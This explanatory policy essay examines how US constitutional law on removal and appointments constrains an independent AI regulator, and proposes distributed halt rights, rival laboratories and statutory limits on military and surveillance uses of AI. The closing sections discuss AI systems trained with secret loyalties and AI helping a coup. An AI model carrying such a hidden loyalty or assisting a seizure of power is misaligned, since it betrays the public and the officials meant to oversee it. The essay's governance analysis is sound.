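The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of commissions probably now serve at the president's pleasure. An agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, and ordering an AI company to stop would clearly count. An eight-year term like the one at Naval Reactors would therefore not protect the head of an AI regulator from being fired. The protection for Senator Sanders's commissioners would also be doubtful.

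The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its distinct history, which a new AI agency would not have. Ballotpedia reported that on the same day, the Court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, in office while her case continued.

Fixed terms can still help a little, because a president who fires someone before the end of a term has to do so openly, and reporters and Congress will ask why. But public pressure can take months to work, and AI could advance a long way in that time. In October 1973 President Nixon lost his attorney general and deputy attorney general before he found an official willing to fire the Watergate prosecutor. Public outcry forced him to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned ten months after the firing.

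### Who appoints the overseers

Dividing the appointments between the president, Congress and the courts would make it harder for one person to choose all the overseers, but the Constitution also limits how they can be divided. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause*, the president must nominate the most senior federal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress can let courts or department heads appoint lower-ranking officers, but a more senior officer must supervise them.

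Congress cannot choose such officials itself. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that congressional leaders could not appoint members of an elections commission, because the commission could make and enforce rules. A law review note, *Congressional Power Under the Appointments Clause After Buckley v. Valeo*, argues that the same principles limit Congress's indirect control over appointments.

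Congress can therefore make an AI overseer largely independent of the president or give it the power to order a stop, but will struggle to do both. Congressional leaders of both parties could choose the members of a body that only investigates and publishes its findings. That body could warn the public about a dangerous project but could not halt it.

Federal judges are an exception, because they serve for life and can issue binding orders. Congress could pass a law limiting training and let state governments, as well as federal officials, sue to enforce it. Judges would need technical advice and couldn't watch training runs every day, but a president couldn't fire them for ordering a halt.

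Congress can also require a minimum number of members, or agreement from both parties, before a commission acts. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could make an agency slow or unable to act. For an AI regulator, it is crucial whether a training run continues or stops during a deadlock. If the regulator needs five of seven votes to stop a run, a president can protect the run by leaving three seats empty. If companies instead need five votes to continue, those vacancies stop the run, which gives the president a reason to fill the seats, though perhaps with allies.

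### Letting several people stop the work

A president who controlled the regulator could misuse its right to stop AI development, either by forbidding it to halt a favoured project or by making it halt the work of a company that had criticised the government.

Giving several people the right to halt a run makes it more likely that someone will act. A federal regulator, a judge, a state official and the company's safety chief could each be allowed to order a short halt. Suppose each has a 50% chance of responding to a real danger. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 94%. But if each also wrongly halts 5% of safe runs, together they will interrupt about 19% of them. Each halt should therefore end within days unless a court extends it.

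The same time limit makes the right to stop a company less useful for punishing critics. An official can stop a company for three days, but has to name a danger listed in law and gains no access to the model. The official can do some harm this way, but can't run the company.

Independent oversight is harder in a state-owned project because the government controls both the work and the regulator. The project's safety chief would be a government employee whom the president might be able to remove. In an international project, Forethought would give foreign leaders kill switches. These would be among the few checks that a US president could not remove.

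### Several projects and limits on their use

A government could own two or more laboratories and let them check each other. The United States did this with nuclear weapons when it opened a laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos. Experts at each laboratory later reviewed the other's designs. A similar arrangement for AI could catch mistakes and make it harder for one laboratory's director to train a secret loyalty into a model. It would do little to protect against a president who could replace all the directors.

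Several private companies are a better check on the president than a single merged project, because their leaders don't owe the president their jobs, though the government can still threaten them through contracts and export controls. They also do less to prevent racing. Two or three companies under a common limit on training would keep some independence while reducing the number of dangerous attempts.

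Limits on use matter whoever owns the technology. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids using the army to enforce domestic law, but the Insurrection Act lets the president send in troops in some emergencies. The 1878 law also does not stop a civilian agency from using AI for mass surveillance. Congress could enact the two limits that Anthropic put in its contract, so that they would no longer depend on a supplier's willingness to refuse.

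Such laws have traditionally worked partly because soldiers and officials fear prosecution. An AI system does not fear prison, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents have broad immunity for their official acts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want rules against helping with a coup built into AI systems, and outside experts to check the systems for hidden loyalties. Congress could also require that several named people approve any domestic use of military AI, and that each order be automatically recorded and the record sent to courts and to members of Congress from both parties.

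They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI cannot spread through the whole army. A government that merged every frontier company into a single project would have only one American supplier.
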